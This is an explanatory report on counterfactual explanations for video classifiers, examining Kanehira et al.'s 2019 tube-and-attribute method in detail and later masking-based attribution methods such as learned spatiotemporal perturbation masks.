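# Counterfactual explanations for video classifiers: from selecting regions to generating new footage

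## What it means to explain a video classifier by a counterfactual

A video classifier is a trained neural network that takes a short clip and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "hand waving" or "angry". One way to find out why it returned that label is a counterfactual explanation, which identifies a small, meaningful change to the clip that would have made the classifier return a different one. The classifier being explained is called the target classifier, and its weights stay fixed throughout. Kanehira and colleagues published one of the earliest methods for video in 2019, which could only point to regions already present in a clip. Later methods generate new footage.

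A video classifier receives a clip as a block of numbers. In *Back to the Feature*, Wang, Che and colleagues (2025) trained three classifiers using an existing network design, Video Swin Transformer. The simplest recognises the direction in which a shape moves. It takes 32 frames of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, about 4.8 million numbers in all. It returns a probability for each of four classes (up, down, left and right), and the most probable class is the label. The other two classifiers choose among 8 emotions and 60 actions, respectively. Some video models return a measurement instead of a label. One of the models that Varshney, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) set out to explain in *LD-ViCE* uses a heart ultrasound to estimate the ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the left ventricle that each beat pumps out.

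### Why A and not B

Suppose the classifier labels a clip of a face "angry". The question "Why angry?" has no good short answer, because almost everything in the clip contributes to the label, including the presence of a face. "Why angry and not sad?" is a much narrower question. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys more than 250 social science publications and concludes that people's why-questions have this form even when they don't state the alternative.

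*Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) gives the example of an image classifier that correctly labels a crow. Listing the beak, feathers, wings and feet could explain why it chose crow, but is nearly useless for explaining why it chose crow and not magpie, since a magpie has all of those too. A good answer to the second question would mention the magpie's white colouring. The example follows a rule from the philosopher Peter Lipton that an explanation of why P happened and not Q should cite a cause of P that has no corresponding event in the history of not-Q.

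For a classifier, P is the class it gave (the original class) and Q is the class the questioner has in mind (the target class). The answer depends on Q. For example, Wang and colleagues generated different videos from the same "angry" clip to answer "why angry, not sad?" and "why angry, not happy?".

*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports that the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben doubts that causal explanations are always contrastive, and thinks traditional theories of explanation could cope even if they were. The paper still favours contrastive explanations for AI, for the practical reason that explaining one case is easier than explaining the whole model. That seems right for video classifiers, even if Ruben is correct.

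### The definition and its objective

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, turned the idea into a procedure. They were writing about European data protection law, and their standard example is a person who is refused a loan by a bank's software. Her income was £30,000, and she would have got the loan if it had been £45,000. More generally, the model returned score p because certain variables had certain values, and it would have returned p′ if those variables had taken other values while everything else stayed constant. An ideal explanation changes the values as little as possible. It describes how the output depends on facts outside the model without describing the model's internal workings.

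To find such an input, Wachter and colleagues hold the model's weights fixed and solve

$$\arg\min_{x'}\ \max_{\lambda}\ \ \lambda\,\bigl(f_w(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x,x')$$

where x is the original input, x′ the candidate, f_w the model with weights w, y′ the output wanted and d a measure of distance. The first term punishes a candidate that misses the target output, and the second punishes one that strays from the original. In practice they solve for x′, raise λ, and solve again until the output is close enough to y′. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to suit the data. This procedure freezes the weights and adjusts the data.

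The counterfactual depends heavily on the distance function d. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race, then asked what would have to differ for the network to predict an average result. For a student with a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48, a search using plain squared distance, with race restricted to its two permitted values, returned a grade average of −1.6. When they scaled each variable by its spread in the data, the search returned a grade average of 3.5 and an exam score of about 33, which is at least possible. Only the distance function had changed, so the explanation partly reflects how the researcher chose to measure closeness. That choice is harder for videos, which have no obvious distance function, than for students described by three variables.

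Two cautions apply to the rest of this report. Wachter and colleagues point out that a variable may be relevant even if a counterfactual leaves it unchanged, because each counterfactual exposes only some of the dependencies. Freiesleben (2020) warns in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* that a counterfactual can mislead if it is close to the original input but not the closest. Suppose a counterfactual that gets the loan applicant her loan also changes her gender, which has no effect on the model's output. The applicant will conclude that gender played a part. Any unnecessary change in a generated video misleads its viewer in the same way.

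### Three things it is easily confused with

A saliency map, the usual tool for explaining vision models, is a heat map of the pixels that most influenced the output. Varshney and colleagues point out that the map may highlight an object without showing whether adding, removing, resizing or recolouring the object would change the label. A counterfactual has to specify which of these changes would do so.

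An adversarial perturbation is harder to distinguish from a counterfactual. It is a change to the input, usually invisible or meaningless to people, that flips the prediction, and attackers find it by solving essentially the same optimisation problem as above. Wachter and colleagues called it "a counterfactual by a different name". They thought the problem came from distance functions that favour tiny changes to many pixels, and from results that fall slightly outside the space of real images. They also said more research was needed before anyone could rely on counterfactuals for images.

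Researchers disagree about how counterfactual explanations differ from adversarial examples, or whether they differ at all. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, hold that the two are formally equivalent and differ only in whether the features being changed mean something to the person who gets the explanation, as "income" does and the value of pixel 40,112 does not. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, derive conditions under which popular methods for generating the two coincide, and upper bounds on how far apart their solutions can be.

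Freiesleben disagrees that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are equivalent. On his account, an adversarial example must be misclassified relative to the true label, while a counterfactual may be classified rightly or wrongly. A classifier that is always right would therefore have no adversarial examples, but one could still produce counterfactuals for it, say by turning a handwritten 3 into a similar-looking 9.

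This definition is clear, but a clip that counts as adversarial under it can still explain the classifier well. Suppose a classifier has learned to label clips "diving" when they show a swimming pool. The pool is a shortcut, a feature that goes with a class in the training data but doesn't define it. If a pool is added to a clip of someone standing still, the classifier may return "diving". The label is wrong, so the clip may count as adversarial by Freiesleben's test, but a viewer learns more about the classifier from it than from a clip of a perfect dive. Browne and Swift's criterion, whether a person can see and name what changed, is the more useful of the two for explaining video models.

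Finally, counterfactual generation means making an altered version of some data without aiming to explain a particular model. Wang and colleagues insist on treating it as a separate field. *CounterVid* (2026) is a recent example. In its pipeline, a model proposes other actions that could plausibly happen in a given frame and writes instructions for editing the frame to show each action's end state. A generator then makes a video from each end state. The videos are meant to reduce hallucinations in models that combine video and language, not to explain a classifier's decision. The distinction isn't always this clear. Varshney and colleagues discuss a 2022 generator of heart ultrasound videos by Reynaud and colleagues as an earlier step in counterfactual video explanation, while Wang and colleagues classify the same work as generation.

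### Why video is harder than a still image

Counterfactuals are difficult to find for video partly because the inputs are so large. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, and a 32-frame clip has 32 times as many. This size worsens a problem that Freiesleben explains for images, where searches tend to end in adversarial examples. Training data fill only a tiny part of a high-dimensional input space, so the nearest input with a different label probably lies where the classifier has had no training data and gives unreliable outputs.

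The other part is time. Wang and colleagues define a "pure spatiotemporal feature", here called an order-dependent feature, as one whose label nobody could infer from any single frame, because it takes at least two frames in the right order. Their example is movement direction. Their Shape-Moving dataset contains 64,000 synthetic videos of 65 frames, in each of which one object starts from an arbitrary position and moves towards one of the four edges. A "left" video played backwards becomes a "right" video, although it contains the same frames. The arbitrary start matters because, if every leftward shape started at the right edge, the first frame would be enough to infer the direction.

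An image method applied frame by frame can change the shape's colour or texture without changing the direction it moves. To change the direction, the method has to move the shape in nearly every frame, by amounts that form a smooth path. Frames showing a human body have to be consistent in more ways. For example, an arm that rises in one frame has to be in a plausible position in the next, attached to the same person in the same room.

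Wang and colleagues therefore set five criteria for a counterfactual video, that is, a generated video close to the original which the target classifier assigns to the target class:

- Validity: the target classifier really does return the target class for it.
- Proximity: the edit is minimal and local, and leaves the identity of the scene and its layout alone.
- Actionability: the edit is something a person could plausibly carry out, such as lifting an arm. This rules out tweaks to individual pixels.
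- Realism: the result looks like natural footage of the same kind as the original.
- Spatiotemporal consistency: movements are smooth and physically plausible, and the frames agree with one another.

The criteria can conflict. The smallest edit that achieves validity is often an adversarial perturbation, which fails on actionability, and a convincing change of action may need large movements that reduce proximity. A more awkward problem is that only validity involves the target classifier. A studio could film an actor looking angry and then looking sad, and if the classifier labelled both takes correctly, the second would do well on all five criteria. We would learn that the classifier can recognise that sad face, but we would learn very little about which part of the face it relied on.

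### Latent spaces and diffusion models

The generators behind the newer methods have two main components: an encoder, which is a network that compresses a video into a much smaller block of numbers, and a matching decoder, which turns the block back into a video. The set of possible blocks is the latent space. The encoder that Varshney and colleagues use compresses time as well as the picture, so its blocks cover fewer time steps than the clip has frames. Working in the latent space saves a great deal of computation. Wang and colleagues also rely on it for actionability, because random changes to pixels look like static, whereas changes in the latent space tend to alter shape or movement.

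A diffusion model is a generator that learns to remove noise. In training, random noise ε goes into a real sample x₀ in varying amounts,

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon,$$

where ᾱ_t shrinks as the step number t grows, until hardly anything of x₀ remains. The network learns to predict the noise from the mixture. To generate, one starts from pure noise, lets the network predict the noise in it, removes some, and repeats. A text prompt or a first frame can steer the process. Many diffusion models, including those of both teams, do all of this in the latent space and decode only the result into a video. With a deterministic sampler, the same starting noise and the same conditions always give the same video.

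### What the numbers measure

Papers in this field report largely the same five measures.

| Measure | What it compares | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | The share of generated videos that the target classifier assigns to the target class | Higher |
| SSIM (structural similarity) | Brightness, contrast and structure of matching frames in the original and the generated video; 1 for identical frames | Higher |
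| LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) | Features that a pretrained image network computes from matching frames; 0 for identical frames | Lower |
| FID (Fréchet inception distance) | Statistics of image features across the whole set of original frames and the whole set of generated ones | Lower |
| FVD (Fréchet video distance) | The same statistics, with features from a network that processes clips | Lower |

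Flip rate tests validity. SSIM and LPIPS stand in for proximity, FID for realism, and FVD for realism with motion included. For FID and FVD one computes the mean μ and covariance Σ of the features in each set and then

$$\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\bigl(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\bigr),$$

which is zero when the two sets have the same mean and covariance. For models that return a measurement there is no flip to count, so Varshney and colleagues report the average error between the value they asked for and the value the model gave. They also report temporal consistency, the average similarity of neighbouring frames according to CLIP, a pretrained image-and-text network. Higher is better, although a frozen picture would score a perfect 1.

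These figures are easy to overinterpret. SSIM compares frames at the same moment in the two videos, so making a shape move left instead of down lowers the score even when that is the change the researcher wanted. An invisible adversarial perturbation scores almost perfectly on every measure in the table because it flips the label and leaves the footage practically unchanged. Scores from different papers aren't always comparable either. Wang and colleagues compute LPIPS with the AlexNet network, while Varshney and colleagues use VGG.

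### Three questions for every method

None of these measures is enough to determine whether a generated video explains anything. Three questions are more useful for judging this, and they apply equally to methods that don't generate video.

A counterfactual explanation is limited by the changes its method can show. Kanehira and colleagues' method selects regions and words, so it cannot show a movement that never took place. A generator that can alter only texture cannot reveal that a classifier relies on direction of motion, however good its scores.

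Methods differ in whether the target classifier shapes the changes. In some, its output guides the search at every step. In others, the generator makes the video without input from the classifier, which only labels it afterwards.

A counterfactual also depends on the distance function, as the law student example showed, on the footage used to train the generator, and on any text prompt the generator receives. If the prompt contains the word "sad", the generator may produce downturned mouths because sad faces in its training data had them, and the classifier may return "sad" even though it relies on the eyebrows.

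## Kanehira et al. 2019: choosing a region and a word

Kanehira, Takemoto and colleagues (2019), in *Multimodal Explanations by Predicting Counterfactuality in Videos*, built a system that answers "why A and not B?" by selecting part of the clip and labeling it with a word or phrase. In their main example, the target classifier labels a clip "pole vault" and a user asks why not "long jump". The system draws a box on the footage and prints "using pole" beside it.

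The box marks a tube, a region that moves continuously through the frames and occupies at most one position in each. The words name an attribute, a property from a fixed list. Every answer has the form "A, not B, because attribute s is in tube R", and the system can return several pairs of attribute and tube for one question. According to a footnote, the answer is supposed to mean that the classifier would have chosen B instead of A without those things in the clip, though this may not be true of the classifier.

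Kanehira and colleagues added the word because a region alone is ambiguous. A box around a runner's legs could refer to the speed of the run or to the track underneath. They also wanted the score to depend on both classes, since some regions, such as the runway, may support "pole vault" and "long jump" equally well. The score, which they call counterfactuality, should therefore be high only when the tube supports A more than B and also contains s.

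### Scoring a tube and an attribute

Kanehira and colleagues train the system's two networks one after the other. The first, the target classifier, is an ordinary action recogniser with nine convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, and it takes 16 frames of 112 by 112 pixels. They then freeze its weights and train an auxiliary network, the explanation model, which receives the classifier's intermediate outputs instead of the pixels.

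Write h for the convolutional layers and f for the layer that follows them, so that the classifier's probabilities are

$$p(c\mid x)=f(h(x)).$$

The output of h is a grid with width, height and time axes. Each cell holds a list of numbers, called features, that roughly describe what is happening at that place and moment. Networks of this kind often merge neighbouring frames, but Kanehira and colleagues removed the merging so that the grid keeps one time step per frame.

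The explanation model has one linear scorer for each pair of class c and attribute s. With 16 classes and 39 attributes, that makes 624 scorers. Each one runs over every cell of the grid and produces a score map m_cs, which should be high where the features look like class c with attribute s. To compare the original class A with the target class B, the model subtracts one map from the other, cell by cell:

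$$\Delta m_{A,B,s}=m_{A,s}-m_{B,s}.$$

A positive cell favours "pole vault, using pole" over "long jump, using pole". The score of a whole tube is the sum of its cells, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1 by a sigmoid function:

$$y_{A,B,s,R}=\sigma\Bigl(\sum_{(i,j,t)\in R}\Delta m_{A,B,s}[i,j,t]\Bigr),\qquad \sigma(a)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}.$$

A tube's score is the sum of its cells' values, not their average, so sixteen cells of 0.5 score the same as four cells of 2. A long tube with weak evidence can therefore outscore a short one with strong evidence.

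Separate weights for 624 scorers would be a lot to learn from a few hundred videos. Kanehira and colleagues therefore build each scorer's weights from one vector for the class and one for the attribute:

$$w_{cs}=w_c\odot w_s+w_c+w_s,$$

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. This economy has a side effect that they don't discuss. If one subtracts the scorer for B from the scorer for A, the lone w_s drops out:

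$$w_{As}-w_{Bs}=(w_A-w_B)\odot(1+w_s).$$

So a pole detector that works the same way in every sport doesn't affect the score through that term. The attribute can only strengthen or weaken the features that separate A from B. The highest-scoring attribute is the one that strengthens the right features, which may not be the one that best describes what is in the tube.

Objects also vary in size and shape, so Kanehira and colleagues take features from the last two convolutional layers, which gives two scales, and score boxes of 2 by 2, 2 by 3, 3 by 2 and 3 by 3 cells at each scale. They use the same 3 by 3 block of weights for every box and weight each cell by how much of it the box covers. The difference map gains two more axes, for scale and shape, and the search for tubes works as before.

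### Finding the best tube

A tube may start and end at any frame, and from one frame to the next it may stay in the same cell or move to an adjacent one. The number of tubes grows very quickly with the size of the grid, so the system can't check them one by one.

A small example, with three positions in a row and four frames, shows how it avoids this. Even this grid allows 108 different tubes. Each cell below gives the difference value and then, in brackets, the best total of any tube ending there.

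| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | −1 (−1) | 3 (5) | −4 (1) | 0 (6) |
| Position 2 | 2 (2) | −1 (1) | 1 (6) | −1 (5) |
| Position 3 | 0 (0) | −2 (0) | −1 (0) | 2 (8) |

The total in each bracket is the cell's own value plus the largest total at most one position away in the previous frame, if that total is above zero. If it isn't, starting a new tube in the cell is better, and the total is just the cell's own value. Position 1 in frame 2 has the value 3, and the totals within reach are −1 and 2, so its total is 5. Position 2 in frame 3 has the value 1, and adding that 5 gives 6. Position 3 in frame 4 has the value 2, which brings the total to 8.

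The highest total in the table is 8, so the best tube ends there. Retracing the choices gives positions 2, 1, 2, 3, with values 2 + 3 + 1 + 2 = 8.

The same procedure finds the worst tube if we flip the sign of every value first and flip the result back afterwards. The worst tube takes positions 1, 2, 1, 2, which sum to −1 − 1 − 4 − 1 = −7. In frame 2 it takes the −1 at position 2 rather than the lower −2 at position 3, because a tube can't move from position 1 to position 3 in one frame.

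The supplement to *Multimodal Explanations by Predicting Counterfactuality in Videos* (2019) includes this algorithm and credits it to Tran, Yuan and Forsyth, who used it in 2014 to detect events in video. The method extends Kadane's algorithm, which finds the run of consecutive numbers with the largest sum in a list.

Kanehira and colleagues' contribution was to turn this algorithm into a neural network layer, called the maximum-subpath layer. At each frame, the layer sets negative totals to zero, takes the largest total in every 3 by 3 neighbourhood and adds the next frame's values. At the end, it takes the largest total on the grid. Software libraries already contain all of these operations, so the layer runs on a graphics processor, and the computation it needs grows only with the number of cells.

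Gradients can also pass through the layer, so it can be used in training. They identify the best tube, because the derivative of the best total with respect to a cell is 1 if that tube passes through the cell and 0 otherwise.

### Training on the worst tube

To answer a question, the finished system takes A and B, finds the highest-scoring tube for every attribute on the list, and returns the few attribute-tube pairs with the highest scores. It always returns something, even if the best score is low.

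Training uses the worst tube instead. The explanation model needs no examples of good explanations, because a clip that belongs to class A also doesn't belong to any other class B. For a clip x whose annotated attributes are S(x), the loss is

$$\ell(x,A)=\frac{1}{|S(x)|}\sum_{s\in S(x)}\ \sum_{B\neq A}-\log\Bigl(\min_{R}\,y_{A,B,s,R}\Bigr).$$

Kanehira and colleagues sample the class A in this formula from the target classifier's predicted probabilities instead of using the true label, so the explanation model learns from the classifier's predictions, including the wrong ones.

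In the example above, the worst tube sums to −7, which the sigmoid turns into about 0.0009. This tube adds about 7.0 to the loss, whereas the best tube would have added about 0.0003. The gradient therefore pushes up only the four cells on the worst tube.

Kanehira and colleagues explain this choice by saying that the loss can't cover every tube. But a tube can consist of a single cell, so the loss only gets close to zero when every cell in the map favours A, including cells that show empty sky. This is an odd training goal for a system that is supposed to show people where the evidence is. The explanation model can't fully reach it, because the same linear weights have to serve for every cell of every clip. Some cells therefore still favour A more than others, and the tubes the model picks depend on those differences.

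The loss also covers only attributes that the clip has, so no term penalises the model for giving "using pole" a high score in a clip without a pole. The model learns which class a pole is evidence for when one is present, but it learns only indirectly to tell whether a clip contains a pole.

### The link to mutual information

Kanehira and colleagues also offer a theoretical justification for the loss. Conditional mutual information measures how much the attribute reveals about the class once the clip and the tube are known. If minimising the loss raised it, the words would depend strongly on the classifier's decision, which is what an explanation needs. In outline, their argument is

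$$\mathrm{MI}(c,s\mid x,R)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[\log \hat p(c\mid s,x,R)\bigr]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{B\neq A}\min_R \log\sigma\bigl(\Delta m_{A,B,s}[R]\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where p̂ is the probability that the explanation model's scores imply, and the right-hand side is the loss with its sign reversed. The first step drops an entropy term, which can't be negative. The second replaces the choice among all classes by a series of two-way contests between A and each B, and replaces the average tube by the worst one. The published version leaves out the logarithm in its last lines. The inequality can't hold without it, since it would place a positive number below a negative one.

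Even with the logarithm restored, the argument proves little. The logarithm of a probability is never positive and mutual information is never negative, so the bound holds trivially.

The data distribution that Kanehira and colleagues use has a worse problem. They treat each of a clip's annotated attributes as equally likely, whichever class is drawn from the classifier's probabilities. Once the clip is known, the attribute therefore carries no further information about the class. The mutual information in the data is zero however good the explanation model becomes, so the case for the method has to rest on the experiments.

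### Data and results

No dataset for this task existed, so Kanehira and colleagues extended two collections of action videos. Olympic Sports has 783 videos in 16 classes, and UCF101-24 has 3,204 videos in 24 classes. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, assigned attributes to every video and drew boxes around them in the test videos. This produced 39 attributes and 949 boxes for Olympic Sports, and 40 attributes and 6,128 boxes for UCF101-24. The lists in the supplement reverse the attribute counts, with 40 names for Olympic Sports and 39 for UCF101-24. The attributes include objects ("With Pole", "Object is Rope Like"), postures ("Posture is Sitting") and movements ("Somersault in Air").

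Kanehira et al. test the tube by masking it, which means setting the pixels inside it to zero and running the classifier again. They record whether the probability of the original class goes down. They also record whether the target class is among the classes whose probability goes up the most, which they call negative class accuracy.

To test the word, Kanehira et al. find the annotator-drawn box that overlaps most with the tube and check whether its attribute matches the system's output. They test only clips that the classifier labelled correctly.

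Kanehira et al. had no earlier method to compare against, so they used simple baselines. For UCF101-24, the baseline region is a box from an existing action detector. For Olympic Sports, it is a 32-by-32-pixel square in the centre of every frame, where the athlete usually is. The baseline for words is a random attribute.

| Test | Olympic Sports: method | Olympic Sports: baseline | UCF101-24: method | UCF101-24: baseline |
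|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking lowers the original class's probability | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Target class among the three largest gains | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| Attribute correct, top 1 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Attribute correct, top 3 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| Attribute correct, top 5 | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.13 |

The second row averages over the three most probable classes other than the original. The result hardly changes when the classifier has two or three fully connected layers after the convolutional ones. The method stays between 0.59 and 0.64, and the baseline between 0.43 and 0.46.

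The method's lead shrinks when the average includes improbable target classes, such as "bowling" rather than "high jump" for a video of a pole vault. Kanehira and colleagues suspect that very different classes share no pattern that distinguishes them from the original class. They don't think this matters much, because people tend to ask about classes that are hard to tell apart, which seems fair.

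The first row is the easiest to overrate because any fall in probability counts, however small, and blanking out the athlete will usually cause one. The baseline scores 0.76 on Olympic Sports with a fixed square that covers about 8% of each frame. Kanehira and colleagues don't report the sizes of the tubes, which may be larger or smaller than the baseline regions, so part of the difference in scores could come from how much of the picture is blanked out.

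The figures for attributes are a large improvement only over random guessing, which yields one in 40 (0.025) or five in 40 (0.125). Beating that baseline doesn't show that the tube is in the right place. A harder baseline would be to ignore the tube and pick the attribute that annotators gave most often to videos of the predicted class, which for pole vault might be "With Pole".

The task is difficult because the objects are often small and the Olympic Sports list contains near-duplicates. For example, "With Pole", "Two hand holding pole" and "One hand holding pole" could all be reasonable answers. Kanehira and colleagues acknowledge that this score could be improved.

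### Whether the prediction flips

None of these tests checks the footnote's claim that the classifier would choose B if the named things weren't in the clip. Negative class accuracy only requires B to be among the classes that gain most.

Suppose the classifier gives "pole vault" a probability of 0.95 and "long jump" 0.01. After masking, "pole vault" has 0.90 and "long jump" 0.05, and no other class has gained as much. The explanation passes the test, although the classifier still predicts "pole vault" with high confidence. The footnote also describes removing all the named things together, whereas the experiments evaluate each attribute-tube pair separately. The paper doesn't include flip rate, the usual measure for later methods.

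The test is also weaker than it looks as a check on whether the tube answers the question about B in particular. Probabilities sum to one, so whatever the original class loses must go to other classes, often the runners-up. If masking any part of the athlete shifted probability to the same three runners-up, each would count as a success, even if the system showed the same tube for all three questions.

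The baseline uses the same region for every target class, yet it scores 0.45 on Olympic Sports, where guessing would give 0.20. The method scores 0.17 to 0.19 higher than the baseline, which is evidence that its tubes are better chosen than a central square or a detector's box. Showing that the tubes are specific to B would require masking the tube for B and, separately, the tube for another class C, then comparing how much B gains in each case.

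Two later papers describe the method slightly inaccurately. Varshney and colleagues write that it "is limited to masking or retrieving existing regions", but it selects tubes, and the researchers mask video only afterwards, to evaluate the selection. The user doesn't receive a masked video. They also describe the output as tubes and attributes whose presence would alter the decision, but according to the footnote, their absence would.

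Wang and colleagues say the regions can push the prediction towards the other class, but the tests do not establish whether they can. Joshi, Walambe and Kotecha make a bigger mistake in an earlier survey, *A Review on Explainability in Multimodal Deep Neural Nets* (2021). They write that the same work trains prediction and explanation jointly, but Kanehira and colleagues freeze the classifier before they train the explanation model. Joshi, Walambe and Kotecha seem to be describing a different 2019 paper, by Kanehira and Harada, about explaining with complementary examples.

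For many questions, no choice of tube could make the footnote's claim true. One example is the main example reversed, where the question is why a clip is "long jump" and not "pole vault". The obvious answer is that there's no pole, but the system can only name something that is present. It might return "Jump Forward" with a tube around the athlete, but removing the athlete from a long jump doesn't produce a pole vault. Miller's crow presents the same problem because it lacks the magpie's white colouring. The method suits cases in which A has something that B doesn't, and fails in the reverse case.

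### A fixed list of words

The system can only report attributes on its list, so a list of sensible attributes will tend to make a classifier look sensible. If a classifier labels clips "diving" because they show a swimming pool, the system cannot report this, since the UCF101-24 list in the supplement contains no word for water. It would have to return something else, perhaps "Body Motion is Diving", and a user would conclude that the classifier works as it should.

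One of the published examples reads "Biking not Skateboarding because Posture is Sitting". Posture is a good way to tell the two apart, since cyclists usually sit and skateboarders don't, but the example doesn't show whether the classifier uses posture, the wheels or the road. Kanehira and colleagues distinguish two aims of explanation methods. Justification means giving a reason that people would accept as correct, which researchers check against human answers, while introspection means showing what the model relied on, which they check by changing the input. Kanehira and colleagues place their own work under introspection, with an element of justification. Their masking experiment tests whether the tube matters to the classifier, and the annotators' boxes test whether the word matches human opinion, but no experiment tests whether the classifier relied on what the word describes.

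The list does include some features that depend on frame order. In another published example, the explanation for "rope climbing, not salsa spin" is "Body Motion is Vertical Up", and the same clip would show a descent if played backwards. So the system's explanations can include a direction of movement, which a saliency map can't show. But masking the tube removes the climber, the movement and usually the rope all at once, so the test can't show which of them mattered.

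Later work has changed where the words come from. Much of it concerns concept bottleneck models, classifiers that first score a list of named concepts and then compute the label from those scores alone. *Drop the Details, Get the Gist* (2026) uses a language model to write the list from descriptions of the steps in instructional videos, because compiling it by hand would take too much work. It describes the choice of concepts as a key factor in both accuracy and interpretability. *Concepts in Motion* (2025) uses GPT-5 to generate concepts suited to each dataset in one experiment, and a vision-language model to find them for its main results. These lists take less work to make and can be longer, but they still consist of phrases.

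For video, the more basic difficulty is that people have few words for exact movements. *Disentangled Concepts Speak Louder Than Words* (2025) introduces DANCE, a system that still uses text for objects and scenes but represents movement as sequences of body poses. The user sees a moving stick figure where Kanehira and colleagues would have printed "Body Motion is Jumping Forward".

Pose sequences also leave gaps. *TraCE* (2026) points out that DANCE describes one person at a time, so it can't directly represent the path of a ball or the interaction between two players. *TraCE* also criticizes the reliance on words in another system, whose concepts all come from language. Seven years after Kanehira et al., researchers were still looking for a vocabulary that covers what video classifiers might respond to.

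### A second model in between

The other limit is that the scores come from the explanation model, which may not use the same evidence as the target classifier. The explanation model takes the classifier's features as input and is trained on the classifier's predictions. But it learns its own weights for turning those features into a decision, and the scores don't use the classifier's last layer, which does that step in the classifier.

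Suppose the features record both the pole and the runway markings, but the classifier's last layer uses only the markings. The explanation model has to separate "pole vault" from "long jump" using the same features. The pole is excellent evidence for that, so the model will probably use it and report "using pole", which correctly describes the clip but not what the classifier relied on. The masking test offers some protection against this error, because masking the pole shouldn't change the output much if the classifier ignores poles. But a score of 0.62 is an average over a test set, so a user can't tell from it whether a particular explanation reflects what the classifier used.

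The position of a tube is uncertain for a related reason. Each convolutional layer combines neighbouring cells, so after nine layers a single cell draws on a large part of the picture and on several frames. A high score in one cell may therefore come from evidence elsewhere in the footage.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) describes an extreme way in which a learned explainer can go wrong. It examines systems that train one network to select the important parts of an input and another to predict the label from the selection. The selecting network can end up choosing the label itself and encoding it in its choice of parts. The prediction is then accurate, but the selection doesn't show which parts mattered. Kanehira and colleagues avoid this version of the problem because they run the masked clips through the original classifier rather than a new network trained alongside the explainer.

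The milder version of the objection remains, and it also applies outside video. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes the same objection to probes, which are small models that researchers train to read concepts out of a finished language model. Ordinary training optimises only for prediction, so the model's output may not depend on a concept that the probe can read.

Users of Kanehira and colleagues' system therefore can't tell what went wrong when an explanation looks wrong. If it returns "using pole" with a tube over an empty patch of grass, the classifier may have learned to recognise stadium grass, or the explanation model may have made a mistake. *A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts* (2021) describes this as a general weakness of explanations produced by a separate method after training, and proposes training the explanation together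 with the classifier. Concept bottleneck models link the two even more closely, because they predict labels from concept scores alone. Neither approach helps someone who already has a trained classifier and wants to know why it predicted "pole vault".

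## Masking, freezing and swapping parts of a video

Anyone with a trained classifier can probe it by changing a clip and running the classifier again, without building a second model. Between 2017 and 2021, several groups built explanation methods on this idea, first for images and then for video. The methods work almost entirely with existing footage, blurring part of it, freezing a frame, reversing the order of frames or copying in a piece of another picture. They differ in how they choose what to change.

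### Learned masks

An old way to find the important parts of an image is to slide a grey patch over it and record how far the classifier's score falls at each position. This misses regions that matter only in combination, and trying every combination would take far too long. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, replaced the trial and error with an optimisation. Their mask m gives each pixel a value between 0 (delete) and 1 (keep), and gradient descent looks for the mask that minimises

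$$\lambda\lVert 1-m\rVert_1+f_c\bigl(\Phi(x_0;m)\bigr),$$

where x₀ is the original image, Φ(x₀; m) the image after deletion and f_c the probability of the original class. The first term penalises every deleted pixel, and the second penalises a probability that stays high. After 300 steps this usually leaves a small region whose removal stops the classifier from recognising the object. The search also works the other way round, for the smallest region that keeps the probability high when everything else goes.

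The objective resembles the one from Wachter and colleagues, but it allows only deletion and requires only that the original class's score fall, whichever class rises in its place. The mask therefore explains why the classifier predicted class A, but not why it predicted A rather than B.

Deleting a pixel means replacing it with some other value. Fong and Vedaldi tried an average colour, random noise and heavy blur, and used blur for most of their results. In an image of the class "chocolate sauce", their mask covered a spoon but not the jar of sauce. When they blurred each object by hand, blurring the spoon lowered the class score more. They suspected that the training images contained more spoons than jars, and the images they checked seemed to confirm it. Running the classifier on an edited image can also show that a heat map is wrong. Another method's heat map highlighted the rear bumper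 of a truck, but blurring the bumper raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850.

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) places this method in a general framework for explanations that work by removing information. For video, Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution*, search for the part to keep. They fix its size in advance at 5, 10, 15 or 20% of the pixels, and blur the rest. If the mask is smooth only within each frame, some frames keep large regions and others almost nothing, so Li and colleagues add a term for smoothness over time:

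$$\min_M\ \lambda_1L_S(M)+\lambda_2L_K(M)-\Phi_c(M\otimes X).$$

Φ_c is the probability of class c for the masked clip. L_S holds the kept share of the clip at the chosen size, and L_K rewards a mask whose high values cluster in small ellipsoids spanning several frames. The kept regions are roughly tube-shaped, like those of Kanehira and colleagues, but the method doesn't need a fixed list of box sizes. *Gradient Frequency Modulation for Visually Explaining Video Understanding Models* (Lin, Bao and colleagues, 2021) addresses the same patchiness by adjusting the frequencies of the gradient maps.

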